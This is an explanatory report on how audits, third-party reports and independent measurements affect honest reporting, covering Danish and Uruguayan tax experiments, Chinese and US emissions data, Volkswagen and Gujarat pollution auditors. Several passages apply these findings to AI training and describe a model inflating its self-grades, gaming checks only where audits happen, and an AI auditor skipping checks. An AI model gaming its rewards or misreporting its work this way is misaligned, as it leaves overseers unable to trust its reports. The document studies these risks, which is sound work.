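With third-party reporting, *p*(*e*) stays low as long as the taxpayer hides only self-reported income, then jumps almost to 1 when reported income falls below what the third parties have reported. Suppose an employee earns $50,000 in wages, which the employer reports, and $2,500 from repairing bicycles for neighbours, which nobody else reports. The tax rate is 30%, the penalty equals the evaded tax, and the authority has a 5% chance of discovering the repair work.

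| Income hidden | Detection probability | Tax evaded | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 from repairs | 0.05 | $300 | $270 |
| All $2,500 from repairs | 0.05 | $750 | $675 |
| All $2,500 from repairs and $1,000 in wages | 1 | $1,050 | −$1,050 |

In the last row, a computer detects the missing wages and the authority investigates. In the model, an investigation uncovers everything, so the employee also loses the gain from hiding the repair income. The employee therefore does best by hiding all the repair income and none of the wages. The employee then reports 95% of their income, although the chance of detection is only 5%, compared with the 50% that random audits alone would need.

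The example exaggerates evasion of self-reported income, since Danish taxpayers reported most of theirs. They may have done so partly because, even for self-reported income, the risk of getting caught rises gradually with the amount hidden. A tax office is more likely to question a restaurant that reports no sales than one that reports slightly too few.

A reward in model training could have the same structure. If a program checks 95% of the points an answer can earn and the policy grades itself on the other 5%, the total score can be close to the truth even when the policy always gives itself full marks on its part. Low average grade inflation would then show only that the program checks most of the score.

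In the basic model, the tax rate has no effect on evasion. Kleven and colleagues tested this at the income above which self-employed people paid the top tax rate. Almost five times as many people reported an income right at this threshold as at nearby levels. Some had evaded tax to get there, but most of the cluster remained after auditors corrected the returns. Of the self-employed people within 40,000 kroner of the threshold, 19.1% were at it before the corrections and 14.2% afterwards. The higher tax rate therefore increased evasion only slightly, and people mostly responded to it in legal ways.

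### How Danish taxpayers responded to audits and letters

Kleven and colleagues tested whether an audit affects later honesty by comparing how reported income changed from one year to the next. People in the audited group raised their reported net income by 2,554 kroner more than people in the unaudited group, a difference equal to 45% of the income the audits had uncovered. Self-reported income accounted for 2,322 kroner of this difference, while the change in third-party reported income was too small to distinguish from chance. These amounts would be smaller for the population as a whole, because the experiment included disproportionately many self-employed people.

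Kleven and colleagues attribute the increase to a change in people's beliefs about the risk of being caught. SKAT contacted taxpayers only when an inspector suspected a problem, so most of those who knew about their audit had probably been caught. Taxpayers who knew that an audit had missed their hidden income might have reported less afterwards. Some people may also have learned from the corrections how to fill in a return properly, which would raise reported income even if they didn't fear another audit.

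This part of the experiment resembles training more closely than the letters do, because the check comes before the change in behaviour.

SKAT sent the letters to employees in April 2008, about a month before the deadline for changing a return. By then, it had sent everyone a return filled in with the third-party information. It told a third of the employees by letter that it would certainly audit them, told another third that it would audit half of their group, and sent the rest no letter.

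| Announced chance of an audit | Extra share of employees who raised their reported income, compared with no letter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.04 percentage points |
| 100% | 1.99 percentage points |

Letters warning of a certain audit had about twice the effect of letters warning of a 50% chance of one. Hardly anyone lowered their reported income in response, so the letters did more than make people check their returns for errors in either direction.

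The effects look small for such strong warnings, partly because the letters went only to employees, who had little self-reported income to correct, and partly because even a guaranteed audit might not find hidden income. Because the amounts varied too much for a precise estimate, Kleven and colleagues counted the people who changed their returns. The second letter doubled that number, but it may not have doubled the total amount of the changes.

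According to Kleven and colleagues, the letters had less effect on people who had been audited the year before, since they already expected closer scrutiny. The evidence for this is weak. The letters made 1.49% of previously audited employees raise their reported net income, almost the same as the 1.54% among other employees. The letters' effects on the two groups differed mainly in how many people lowered their reported income, and that effect was not statistically significant in either group.

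### Does the stated probability matter?

Firms in Uruguay also paid more tax after the authority wrote to them about audits, but the level of audit risk stated in the letter made no difference. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, studied 20,440 small and medium-sized firms that paid value added tax (VAT). A firm charges VAT on its sales and subtracts the VAT it has paid on its purchases. Invoices provide some outside evidence, but Uruguay's were on paper, and the authority could inspect them only during an audit.

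Every firm in the experiment received a letter, so the results don't depend on the effect of simply hearing from the tax office. The basic letter contained general information, and another version added the probability of an audit within three years and the usual penalty. To vary these numbers without lying, Bérgolo and colleagues averaged them over a new random sample of 50 similar firms for each letter. Two similar firms might therefore read that their chances of an audit were 8% and 15%. Across the letters, the probability ranged from 2% to 25% and the penalty from 15% to 68% of the evaded tax.

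Firms that received these numbers paid 6.3% more tax over the next year than firms that received the basic letter. An earlier study estimated that Uruguayan firms evaded 26% of their VAT. If they paid 74 of every 100 pesos owed, paying 6.3% more would recover 4.7 of the missing 26 pesos, or almost a fifth. But firms that read a high probability or a high penalty did not pay noticeably more than firms that read a low one.

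Bérgolo and colleagues also wrote to a separate group of about 4,000 firms that the authority considered risky. Half learned that they had a 25% chance of an audit in the following year, and the other half a 50% chance. The authority had committed to auditing at those rates. Again, the higher probability did not lead to higher payments.

A survey some months later found that the letter with the audit statistics had lowered firms' estimates of the chance of an audit, presumably because many had overestimated it before. The standard model can't explain this result either, since it predicts that firms will pay less tax when they think an audit is less likely. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that the mention of audits frightened firms, and that frightened people largely ignore probabilities. They compare audits to scarecrows, which frighten birds without posing any real danger.

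However, none of the letters described a risk high enough to make evasion unprofitable on average, so a firm that cared only about its average profit would have kept evading. With the highest probability and penalty, *p*(1 + θ) is 0.25 × 1.68, or 0.42, far below 1. Even a 50% chance of an audit gives about 0.65 at the average penalty. Bérgolo and colleagues assume that small firms dislike risk and should therefore evade less as the risk grows, but calculations based on this assumption predict a stronger response than they observed.

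The Danish letters may have produced a different result because one of them said an audit was certain. People who ignore the difference between a 25% and a 50% chance of an audit may still notice the difference between a possible audit and a certain one. The studies also measured different outcomes, since the Danish one counted people who changed their returns and the Uruguayan one added up payments.

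Training responds only to rewards a model has received. Developers therefore can't expect the extra honesty that Uruguay gained from a letter unless the model reads about the checks, as the OpenAI agents did.

### When firms correct one number and change another

Outside reports can make the checked part of a return accurate without making the firm pay much more tax. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied Ecuador's first large-scale use of third-party reports. In 2011 and 2012, the tax authority sent almost 8,000 emails to firms that had declared less revenue than appeared in its other records, which included purchases reported by the firms' customers, credit card sales and customs data. The emails asked each firm to correct a return it had already filed, so any change had to come from what the firm reported and not from how much business it did.

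Only 11% to 19% of firms, depending on the round, filed a corrected return within a few months of the request. Some never received the email. The authority also had little power to enforce the request, because Ecuadorian law let it prosecute a firm for not correcting its return only if it had delivered the notice by hand, and hand delivery would have cost too much.

The first round of emails did not say how much revenue the authority knew about. Firms that raised their reported revenue in response added only 36 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. Later emails included the authority's figure, and firms then added 93 cents per dollar. More than a third of the firms that filed a corrected return matched the figure exactly. The firms in the first round had probably underestimated how much the authority knew. But the authority's records left out most cash sales to consumers, so a return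 that matched them could still be far too low.

Firms also increased their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of revenue they added. Because Ecuador taxes profit, the two changes almost cancelled out. One email in the study gives the example of a firm that had declared $190,500 in revenue, $64,800 less than the $255,300 the authority had found. If this firm followed the average pattern, it would add about $60,300 in revenue and $57,900 in costs, so its profit would rise by $2,400 and its tax by about $500.

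The most common change was to "Other Administrative Costs", a category that is hard to verify. The authority had some third-party evidence about costs, but this could show only that a firm had spent at least a certain amount. Inspectors would have had to visit the firm to find out whether any further costs were real, and third-party reports were meant to avoid such visits.

Some of the new costs may have been genuine. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that firms may hide both sales and expenses to look smaller, because the authority is more suspicious of a large business with a tiny profit. They found that 5% of the returns with tax to pay reported lower costs than the third-party records showed. But carelessness alone can't explain the whole pattern, since more than a quarter of the firms that received an email had originally declared no revenue, and more than half of the discrepancies were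 larger than $50,000.

In training, the same thing could happen when only part of a reward has an outside check. Suppose a program verifies the final number in an answer, while the policy grades its own explanation. Penalties for wrong numbers may make the numbers more accurate, but the policy can make up for lost reward by giving its explanations higher grades. A developer who measured only the numbers would miss the higher grades and conclude that the check had fully worked.

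### Paper trails in Chile and the American tax gap

An outside report works best when the person making it has no reason to support a false tax return. VAT often creates this situation between firms, because the seller pays less tax by hiding a sale but the buyer needs a record of it to claim a deduction. The final customer doesn't have this incentive because they can't deduct anything, and they may not care about a receipt.

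*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) used two randomized experiments with more than 400,000 Chilean firms to test whether this paper trail prevents evasion. Announcements of closer monitoring had less effect on sales between firms than on sales to consumers, as one would expect if the paper trail had already kept most sales between firms honest. A check on one firm can also improve the reports of others that trade with it. Warning a firm of an audit led its suppliers to pay more tax, presumably because the firm became more careful to record its purchases.

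Buyers and sellers can still agree to hide a sale. Kleven and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that such collusion is hard to sustain in large firms with proper business records but easier in small ones. AI judges that share the errors of the model they grade pose a related problem, although the shared errors don't require any agreement.

US estimates show a similar pattern across a whole tax system. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) defines the gross tax gap as the difference between the tax owed and the tax paid voluntarily and on time. It projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, about 15% of the tax owed. Its estimates for 2014 to 2016 group income on individual returns by how much information the IRS receives about it from others.

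| Information from third parties | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| Substantial, and the payer deducts tax | 1% |
| Substantial, but no tax deducted | 6% |
| Some | 15% |
| Little or none | 55% |

The last figure is higher than any in the Danish table, but they are not directly comparable because the IRS adds an estimate of the income its auditors miss, while the Danish figures include only what auditors found. Neither the US nor the Danish figures can prove that the reports make taxpayers more honest, because wages differ from business income in many other ways. The Chilean experiments provide better evidence on this point because the firms that received a warning were chosen at random.

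### How little is known about penalties

Field experiments show much less about penalties than about audits. In Denmark, Kleven and colleagues varied audits and announcements but not fines. SKAT rarely fined anyone, so most people who were caught just paid the tax they owed. They still reported more income the following year, so an audit can change behaviour even where a formal penalty is unlikely.

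The letters in Uruguay varied the stated penalty, and firms did not respond to the variation. But Bérgolo and colleagues changed only what firms read about the average penalty, while the penalty a particular firm would face stayed the same. The range of stated penalties was also narrow. At the average audit probability of 11.7%, a penalty would have to be about 7.5 times the evaded tax to make evasion unprofitable on average, and the highest in the letters was 0.68 times. The experiment therefore can't show how firms would respond to a very severe penalty.

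Ecuador provides indirect evidence about the consequences of detection. Most firms did nothing after learning that the tax authority had found a discrepancy, and firms were no more likely to respond when the discrepancy was large. Detection had little effect by itself because the authority could not easily prosecute them.

Laboratory experiments have tested penalties more directly. Participants, usually students, receive some income, decide how much to report and sometimes face an audit. According to Kleven and colleagues, higher penalties consistently make people report more in these experiments, but penalties and audits at realistic levels have only a small effect. Bérgolo and colleagues note that participants usually pay less than $10 in tax, while the firms in their study paid an average of $11,800 a year.

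Data from ordinary tax enforcement don't help much either, because authorities publish few details about audits and penalties. Authorities may also become stricter where evasion is already high, so a simple comparison could make strict enforcement seem to cause evasion. Becker's proposal to replace frequent checks with enormous fines therefore has little direct support from research on taxpayers. Developers who want to use the idea in training would have to test it there.

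### Does conscience explain honest returns?

Many researchers have explained honest tax returns by tax morale, a feeling of duty to pay that leads people to comply even when they could profit by cheating. The Danish results limit how much tax morale can explain, because most taxpayers had little opportunity to cheat successfully. But the results do not rule it out, since people also reported most of the income that nobody else had reported to the tax authority.

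Kleven and colleagues looked for signs of tax morale by predicting which returns auditors would correct. Social and economic characteristics, such as gender, church membership, home ownership and the size of the employer, explained 2.1% of the variation. Information from the return itself, mainly whether it contained self-reported income and how much, explained 17.1%. Using both raised this only to 17.4%. Auditors still corrected the returns of women and church members slightly less often, even after allowing for other differences.

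This comparison may understate the effect of tax morale. Church membership is a poor measure of how strongly someone feels about taxes, and a person without self-reported income has very little to misreport. To measure the effect of tax morale, researchers would need to compare people who have the same opportunity to cheat but differ in their sense of duty.

Appeals to duty have not worked well in experiments. One of the letters in Uruguay listed what the government could provide if evaders hid 10% less, including 42,000 computers for schoolchildren and 500 police officers. The tax authority's staff had expected this kind of appeal to be especially effective. Firms that received it paid 4.3% more than those that received the basic letter, but the difference was not statistically significant and was smaller in other versions of the analysis. Kleven and colleagues cite an experiment in Minnesota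 where appeals to social norms had no effect. Neither result rules out a sense of duty, because a letter may not change the feelings someone already has.

Moral opinions can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In a survey that Bérgolo and colleagues cite, 77.2% of Uruguayans said that evading taxes was never justifiable, compared with 70.9% of Americans. Yet Uruguay was losing about a quarter of its VAT to evasion. The respondents were not necessarily the people who ran the firms, but widespread disapproval of evasion did not stop it.

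Bérgolo and colleagues suggest that fear may explain some of the honesty that others attribute to morale. They point to a US survey in which most taxpayers named the threat of an audit as a major reason for reporting their income truthfully. Fear could also explain why firms in Uruguay paid more after reading a letter about audits, even though the letter lowered their estimate of the risk.

Danish taxpayers hid 0.9% of their self-employment income when a client had reported the payment and 11.6% when nobody had. Neither duty nor a general fear of the tax office easily explains this difference, since either would give people reason to report both kinds of income.

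## Self-reported emissions compared with independent measurements

Governments often rely on companies to report their own pollution, much as they rely on taxpayers to report their own income. A low figure can save a company a fine or the cost of cleaner equipment. Researchers have compared some of these reports with independent measurements by satellites, inspectors and aircraft. Many of the reported figures were too low. Some companies had probably misreported, while others may have correctly applied an inaccurate formula.

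### Chinese power plants under a stricter limit

On 1 July 2014, China tightened its limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust of existing coal power plants. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, but to 50 in "key regions" with heavy pollution and large populations. Monitors in the chimneys recorded the concentration automatically, and the plants had to upload hourly readings to a public website.

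Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared these readings with data from a NASA satellite. The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over an area, whatever its source, so of the 256 plants in four provinces for which they had readings, they compared only 35 relatively isolated ones. Each accounted for at least half of the power-generating capacity within 35 kilometres. The table shows how both measures changed after the deadline, with the study's logarithmic estimates converted to percentages.

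| Region | Change in plants' own readings | Change in satellite measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Key regions (limit of 50) | −40% | 0% |
| Other regions (limit of 200) | −28% | −19% |

In the other regions, the satellite data showed a smaller fall than the plants reported. This is no sign of cheating, because some of the gas over a plant comes from its neighbours. When Karplus and colleagues used only plants with at least 70% of the nearby capacity, the reported emissions and the satellite readings both fell by about 24%.

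In the key regions, the satellite data would have fallen by about 28% if they had followed the plants' readings as closely as they did elsewhere. They did not fall at all, and the 95% interval includes falls of only up to about 17%. However, the key regions supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations, and the estimate from the plants' readings is very uncertain, with an interval from 4% to 62%. If the true fall was near the bottom of that range, the two sources may not conflict.

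Karplus and colleagues also looked for innocent explanations. Other factories might have polluted more after the deadline, hiding a real improvement from the satellite. Readings from those factories showed no significant change, although they were self-reported too. Power plants may also have moved production to boilers without monitors, in which case the readings would have been accurate but would have left out some of the dirtiest boilers.

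Gaps in the data suggest misreporting more directly. Some plants stopped sending data for an average of 19 days, saying their pollution controls were not working properly. Once the deadline had passed, plants in the key regions reported much better compliance after a gap than before it, while readings in the other regions barely changed. This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove falsification, because some plants may have used the time to repair or improve their equipment.

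Many plants reported breaking the rules. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit dropped from 100% to about 50% when the stricter limit took effect. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal, but may have increased where compliance became harder or more expensive.

China's penalties gave plants a reason to manipulate their data, because falsifying data had historically cost less than exceeding the limit. Suppose a plant that admits a breach pays *V*, and a plant that hides one pays *V* + *F* if the authority finds out, which happens with probability *p*. Hiding the breach is cheaper on average when *p*(*V* + *F*) is less than *V*, or

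*p*(1 + *F*/*V*) < 1.

This is the same condition as for tax evasion, with *F*/*V* as the penalty rate. If *F* is smaller than *V*, honest reporting is cheaper only when the authority detects more than half of all false reports.

The satellite covered boilers without monitors and did not depend on the plants' cooperation. But it could not reliably separate one plant from its neighbours, so it could not check most of the 256 plants individually. It also measured the amount of gas in the air, whereas the monitors measured the concentration in the exhaust. Karplus and colleagues therefore had to compare changes over time instead of checking whether a particular reading was correct.

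### The same form completed by a firm or an inspector

An inspector can check a single company much more closely than a satellite can. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) describes an experiment in which the Norwegian environmental agency randomly chose which firms would inspect themselves and which an inspector would visit. The firms imported goods such as electronics, toys and building products from Asia, and the rules concerned hazardous substances in those goods. Telle helped the agency set up the experiment.

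The agency carried out 534 audits between 2008 and 2010 in a population of 1,975 firms. In 420 of them, the firm filled in a form of about eight pages and posted it back. In the other 114, an official visited the firm and filled in the same form. Agency staff then read the forms and decided whether each firm had broken any rule. The forms did not show who had filled them in, but the staff was small, so a reader might sometimes have recognized a case.

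Staff found violations in 54% of the visited firms but in only 30% of those that inspected themselves. The agency chose the type of audit at random, so the true violation rate should have been about the same in both groups. Self-inspection therefore missed at least 44% of the firms that a visit would have caught. The real figure may be higher, since officials can also overlook violations.

Firms may have failed to report some violations by mistake. A firm that doesn't know the rules or what its products contain can fill in the form sincerely and still get it wrong. Telle points out that firms may also choose to remain ignorant. The agency didn't record how serious the violations were, so we can't rule out that firms admitted minor problems and concealed major ones, or the reverse.

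The agency found violations in 41% of firms that had not been audited the year before and 26% of firms that had. A visit reduced the rate by 28 percentage points and a self-inspection by 12. Telle suggests that the agency may have followed up visits more strictly, and that audits also teach firms how to comply. But most of the later audits were self-inspections too, so some firms may only have learned which answers to avoid.

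A warning had no such effect. Before the first audits, the agency wrote to randomly chosen firms that it would audit more importers and might report serious violations to the police. It later found violations in 41% of the firms that received the letter and 33% of those that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Danish employees did respond to letters about audits, but those letters stated a 50% or 100% chance of being audited, whereas the Norwegian letter did not state a probability.

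Telle thinks the agency's leniency explains both results. The agency normally sent a warning when it found a violation and punished only firms that failed to respond. In the economic model, this is close to a penalty rate of zero, at which a firm gains by hiding a violation unless detection is certain. A firm could wait until the agency found a problem, then fix it at no extra cost. Audits would therefore improve compliance at the firms that received them, but the threat of an audit would have no effect on the others.

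### Methane that the formulas miss

Oil and gas companies often calculate their methane emissions instead of measuring them. A company might count its valves, tanks and compressors and multiply each number by a standard emission rate. Suppose it has 100 valves and the standard rate is 0.1 kilograms an hour per valve, so it reports 10 kilograms an hour. If a hatch on one of its tanks is stuck open and releasing another 100 kilograms an hour, the true total is 110, which is 11 times what the company reported, even though it followed the formula correctly.

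Aerial surveys suggest that the United States has underestimated its emissions in this way. In *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements*, Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024) combined 15 aerial campaigns over six regions that together produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. According to the radio station Classical WMHT (2024), they estimated that 2.95% of the gas produced there escaped as methane, compared with the 1.01% estimated by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). These are the figures as first published. The paper was later corrected, as documented in *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*.

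The gap varied greatly between regions. Losses ranged from less than 1% at a site in Pennsylvania to nearly 10% in New Mexico. Technology Networks reported that in the regions surveyed in Pennsylvania and Colorado, the aerial estimates matched EPA's or were lower. The six regions also don't represent the whole country, so multiplying every company's report by three would be wrong.

A few very large leaks account for much of the total. Sherwin told reporters that roughly 1% of sites caused about half of the emissions in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). A standard rate based on a small sample can therefore easily be too low. Suppose researchers measure 50 randomly chosen sites and use the average as the standard rate. The chance that they miss all of the worst 1% is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If they do, their average will be about half the true average, even though every measurement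 was accurate.

Aircraft can find large leaks that no formula predicted, but they pass over a site only briefly and can miss leaks that start later. They also miss many small leaks, so Sherwin and colleagues used simulations to estimate part of each region's total, which means the independent figure also depends partly on a model. The choice of model matters because, by some other estimates, facilities that each emit less than 100 kilograms an hour account for 60% to 86% of the total in US oil and gas regions.

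*Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production* (2026) uses a different instrument, MethaneAIR, which flew over major producing regions in 2023 on a jet at an altitude of about 12 kilometres. From that height, it can map a whole region quickly without access to the sites, so it is well suited to estimating a region's total emissions, which a survey of individual sites has to build up from separate measurements.

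None of these flights can show why a company's figure is too low. In China, the gap appeared mainly where plants faced the toughest limit. An error in the equipment or the method should have appeared in the other regions too, so the pattern suggests that incentives played a part. For methane, a change in the formula can raise reported emissions even if no company leaks more gas. According to *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026), an industry consultant predicted in 2025 that a revised EPA rule would multiply some companies' reported methane by four to ten. Another consultant expected an increase of only about 16%.

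False reporting and inaccurate formulas need different remedies. Audits and fines can discourage a company from entering false numbers, but they don't fix the error when a company correctly applies an inaccurate official formula. The regulator has to improve the formula or require measurements. The two problems can overlap, because companies try to influence the formula and can then report honestly under a rule they helped to weaken. Santarsiero describes documents in which oil and gas companies urged EPA to keep the reporting programme but loosen its methane rules.

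In training, a penalty for inflated grades makes them less likely whether they come from a learned incentive or an honest mistake. But if the model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, the penalty may just teach it to grade everything lower.

### The US reporting programme in late 2026

The future of the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program was still uncertain in late 2026. The program requires about 8,200 large emitters to report each year, and EPA has used their data to compile the national emissions inventory, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026).

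In September 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 categories of emitters, stop collecting reports from local gas distributors, and suspend reporting by the rest of the oil and gas industry until the 2034 reporting year (EPA, 2025). If EPA had adopted the plan unchanged, no industry would have had to report its emissions for 2025.

In February, EPA's final rule *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for the 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026 and postponed a decision on the rest of the proposal. Chemnick reported that the agency expected to have completed the repeal by the new deadline. In August, Santarsiero described the overhaul as still to come. In mid-October, Jones (2026) found in *EPA Regulatory Plan Signals Emissions Shift* that EPA had completed some of its changes to emissions rules, while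 other major proposals were pending.

EPA has also failed to release its annual greenhouse gas inventory two years in a row, according to *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas* (Lyon, 2026). The university has produced its own report to help fill the gap.

Ending the programme would make independent measurements harder to use as a check. An aircraft could still find a large leak, but without a company's report, nobody could tell whether the company had known about the leak or left it out. Researchers would also know less about the many sites no aircraft had visited.

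### When companies know when the check will come

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the people responsible for the pollution know when it will take place. In the United States, many monitors of airborne particles have run only one day in six, on a public schedule. Eric Zou showed in 2021 that satellite measurements of particles in areas with these monitors were about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on the days between. The difference was larger when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal standard.

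The monitors' readings could all be correct and still understate overall pollution, because the monitored days were not typical. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on those days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the temporary reductions. The satellite could measure the air on every day of the cycle, but it could not show which factories or drivers had changed their behaviour.

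An authority could monitor the same number of days but choose them at random. If it checks one day in six this way, a polluter faces a detection probability of 1/6 every day, and a penalty of more than five times the gain makes cheating unprofitable on average. If the authority publishes the dates, the probability is 1 on the monitored day and 0 on the other five, and no penalty can deter cheating on those five days. The average probability is 1/6 in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell which schedule deters cheating better.

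Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US regulators' laboratory test, which was predictable because it used a standard sequence of speeds. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published results from driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, from a different manufacturer, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

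Road tests are less consistent than laboratory tests because hills, traffic and weather affect emissions, so a car may slightly exceed the limit on the road only because the drive was harder. Differences this large were much harder to explain that way, especially when another car did well under similar conditions. But the measurements alone could not prove intent. Volkswagen's intent became clear in September 2015, when EPA accused the company of cheating and it admitted doing so.

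A model in training can also adapt to a predictable check without knowing that there is a schedule. Suppose a developer audits self-grades on mathematics problems, because those have an answer key, but never on essays. Inflated grades then lose reward in mathematics but keep it on essays. Since the prompt shows the type of task, training can produce accurate grades for mathematics and inflated grades for essays. The audits would find very little inflation, and raising the audit probability on mathematics from 10% to 100% would still reveal none of the inflation on essays.

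## Pollution auditors in Gujarat, a trained AI auditor, and how checkers are paid

An audit can improve a report only if the auditor looks for errors and discloses them. When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor can lose a client by disclosing an error. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. A similar problem arises when developers train an AI auditor, because the auditor has its own reward and may learn that checking isn't worth the effort.

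### Auditors who depended on the factories

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor measured the pollution in a factory's wastewater and chimney gases three times a year and reported the results to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the court's rules, auditors could lose their certification for an inaccurate report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factories hired and paid the auditors directly, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

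Audit prices suggest that many auditors didn't take all the measurements. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost around 40,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen factories used a new system and the other 240 kept the old one.

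| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random, by the researchers |
| Fee | Negotiated and paid by the factory | 45,000 rupees from a central fund |
| Second measurements | None | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

Staff from engineering colleges took the second measurements, known as backchecks, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges never audited factories of this kind, so they had no clients to protect. Late in the second year, the staff also took measurements at factories in the old system without warning the auditors, which let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

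Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported. This suggests that auditors often made up a passing figure to save the cost of measuring, even when a true reading would also have passed.

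Across all pollutants, 56% of the backcheck readings were within the limit, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. The auditors therefore falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of factories just below the particulate limit, when only 14% belonged there.

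### Which part of the reform worked?

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. Backchecks alone would do little while factories chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And an auditor assigned at random can't take proper measurements for a fee that doesn't cover their cost.

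In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported compliance less often at factories under the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from more honest or better-funded firms joining the scheme.

Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its effect. The least accurate quarter of auditors then received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000. Reported pollution at the new-system factories had been falling, but it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories just as this pay began. Duflo and colleagues take the jump as a sign that auditors had become more accurate. However, they did not randomize this change separately, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

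An auditor's accuracy affected the fee for every audit. An auditor with ten factories who dropped from the top group to the bottom would lose 175,000 rupees, even though the colleges re-measured only a fifth of the readings. The scheme could therefore make false readings expensive without fining each one heavily. But auditors had improved from the start of the first year, when a bad backcheck had no stated consequence. They may have expected the regulator to exclude them later, or they may have had no reason to please a factory that could not dismiss them.

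### What the factories did

Six months after the last audits, pollution at the new-system factories was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Duflo and colleagues used standard deviations to combine pollutants measured in different units. For one common measure of organic pollution in wastewater, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a factory could become much cleaner and still break the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

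The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the reduction, probably because an accurate audit put them at much greater risk of severe punishment than factories slightly above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. A few extremely high readings in the old-system group also raised the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

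Auditors reported more pollution under the new system even as actual pollution fell, because they were hiding less of it. Self-grading can mislead a developer in the same way. If a new check makes a model grade itself more honestly, its average grade may fall while its answers stay the same or improve.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits of the reform at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300. They also warned that over a longer period, the people doing the backchecks might begin to collude with the auditors.

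Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to Duflo and colleagues. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require auditors to be assigned at random. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause lets auditors accept work from the company responsible for a project. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

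### A game between a solver and an auditor

The basic model of tax evasion assumes a fixed audit probability. Agarwal and colleagues instead modelled an auditor that adjusts how often it checks based on its own rewards and costs.

The solver still gets the built-in benefit Ω from a wrong answer, whether or not the auditor catches it. If *r* is the reward for a good answer and *m* the reward for a caught error, honesty and cheating are worth the same to the solver when the auditor checks with probability

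*p* = Ω/(*r* − *m*).

The auditor earns *c* for catching a wrong answer, loses *f* for accusing an honest one and pays *k* for every audit. In this simple version, auditing means flagging an answer as wrong, so every audit of an honest answer is a false alarm. If a share *h* of answers is honest, an audit is worth on average

(1 − *h*)*c* − *hf* − *k*.

Not auditing is worth zero. The two are equal when

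*h* = (*c* − *k*)/(*c* + *f*).

When *p* and *h* have these values, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. Economists call this a mixed equilibrium because each side sometimes does one thing and sometimes the other. Neither can settle on one action, because if the auditor checked everything, the solver would always be honest and auditing would only cost money. If the auditor then stopped, the solver would gain by cheating again.

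The audit rate depends only on the solver's payoffs, and the honest share depends only on the auditor's. The table shows the results for an invented case with Ω = 0.5, *f* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1.

| | Gap between good and caught answers (*r* − *m*) | Reward for a catch (*c*) | Audit probability | Honest answers | Wrong answers missed, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 25% | 75% | 19% |
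| Larger penalty | 5 | 1 | 10% | 75% | 22.5% |
| Larger reward for catches | 2 | 2 | 25% | 86% | 10% |

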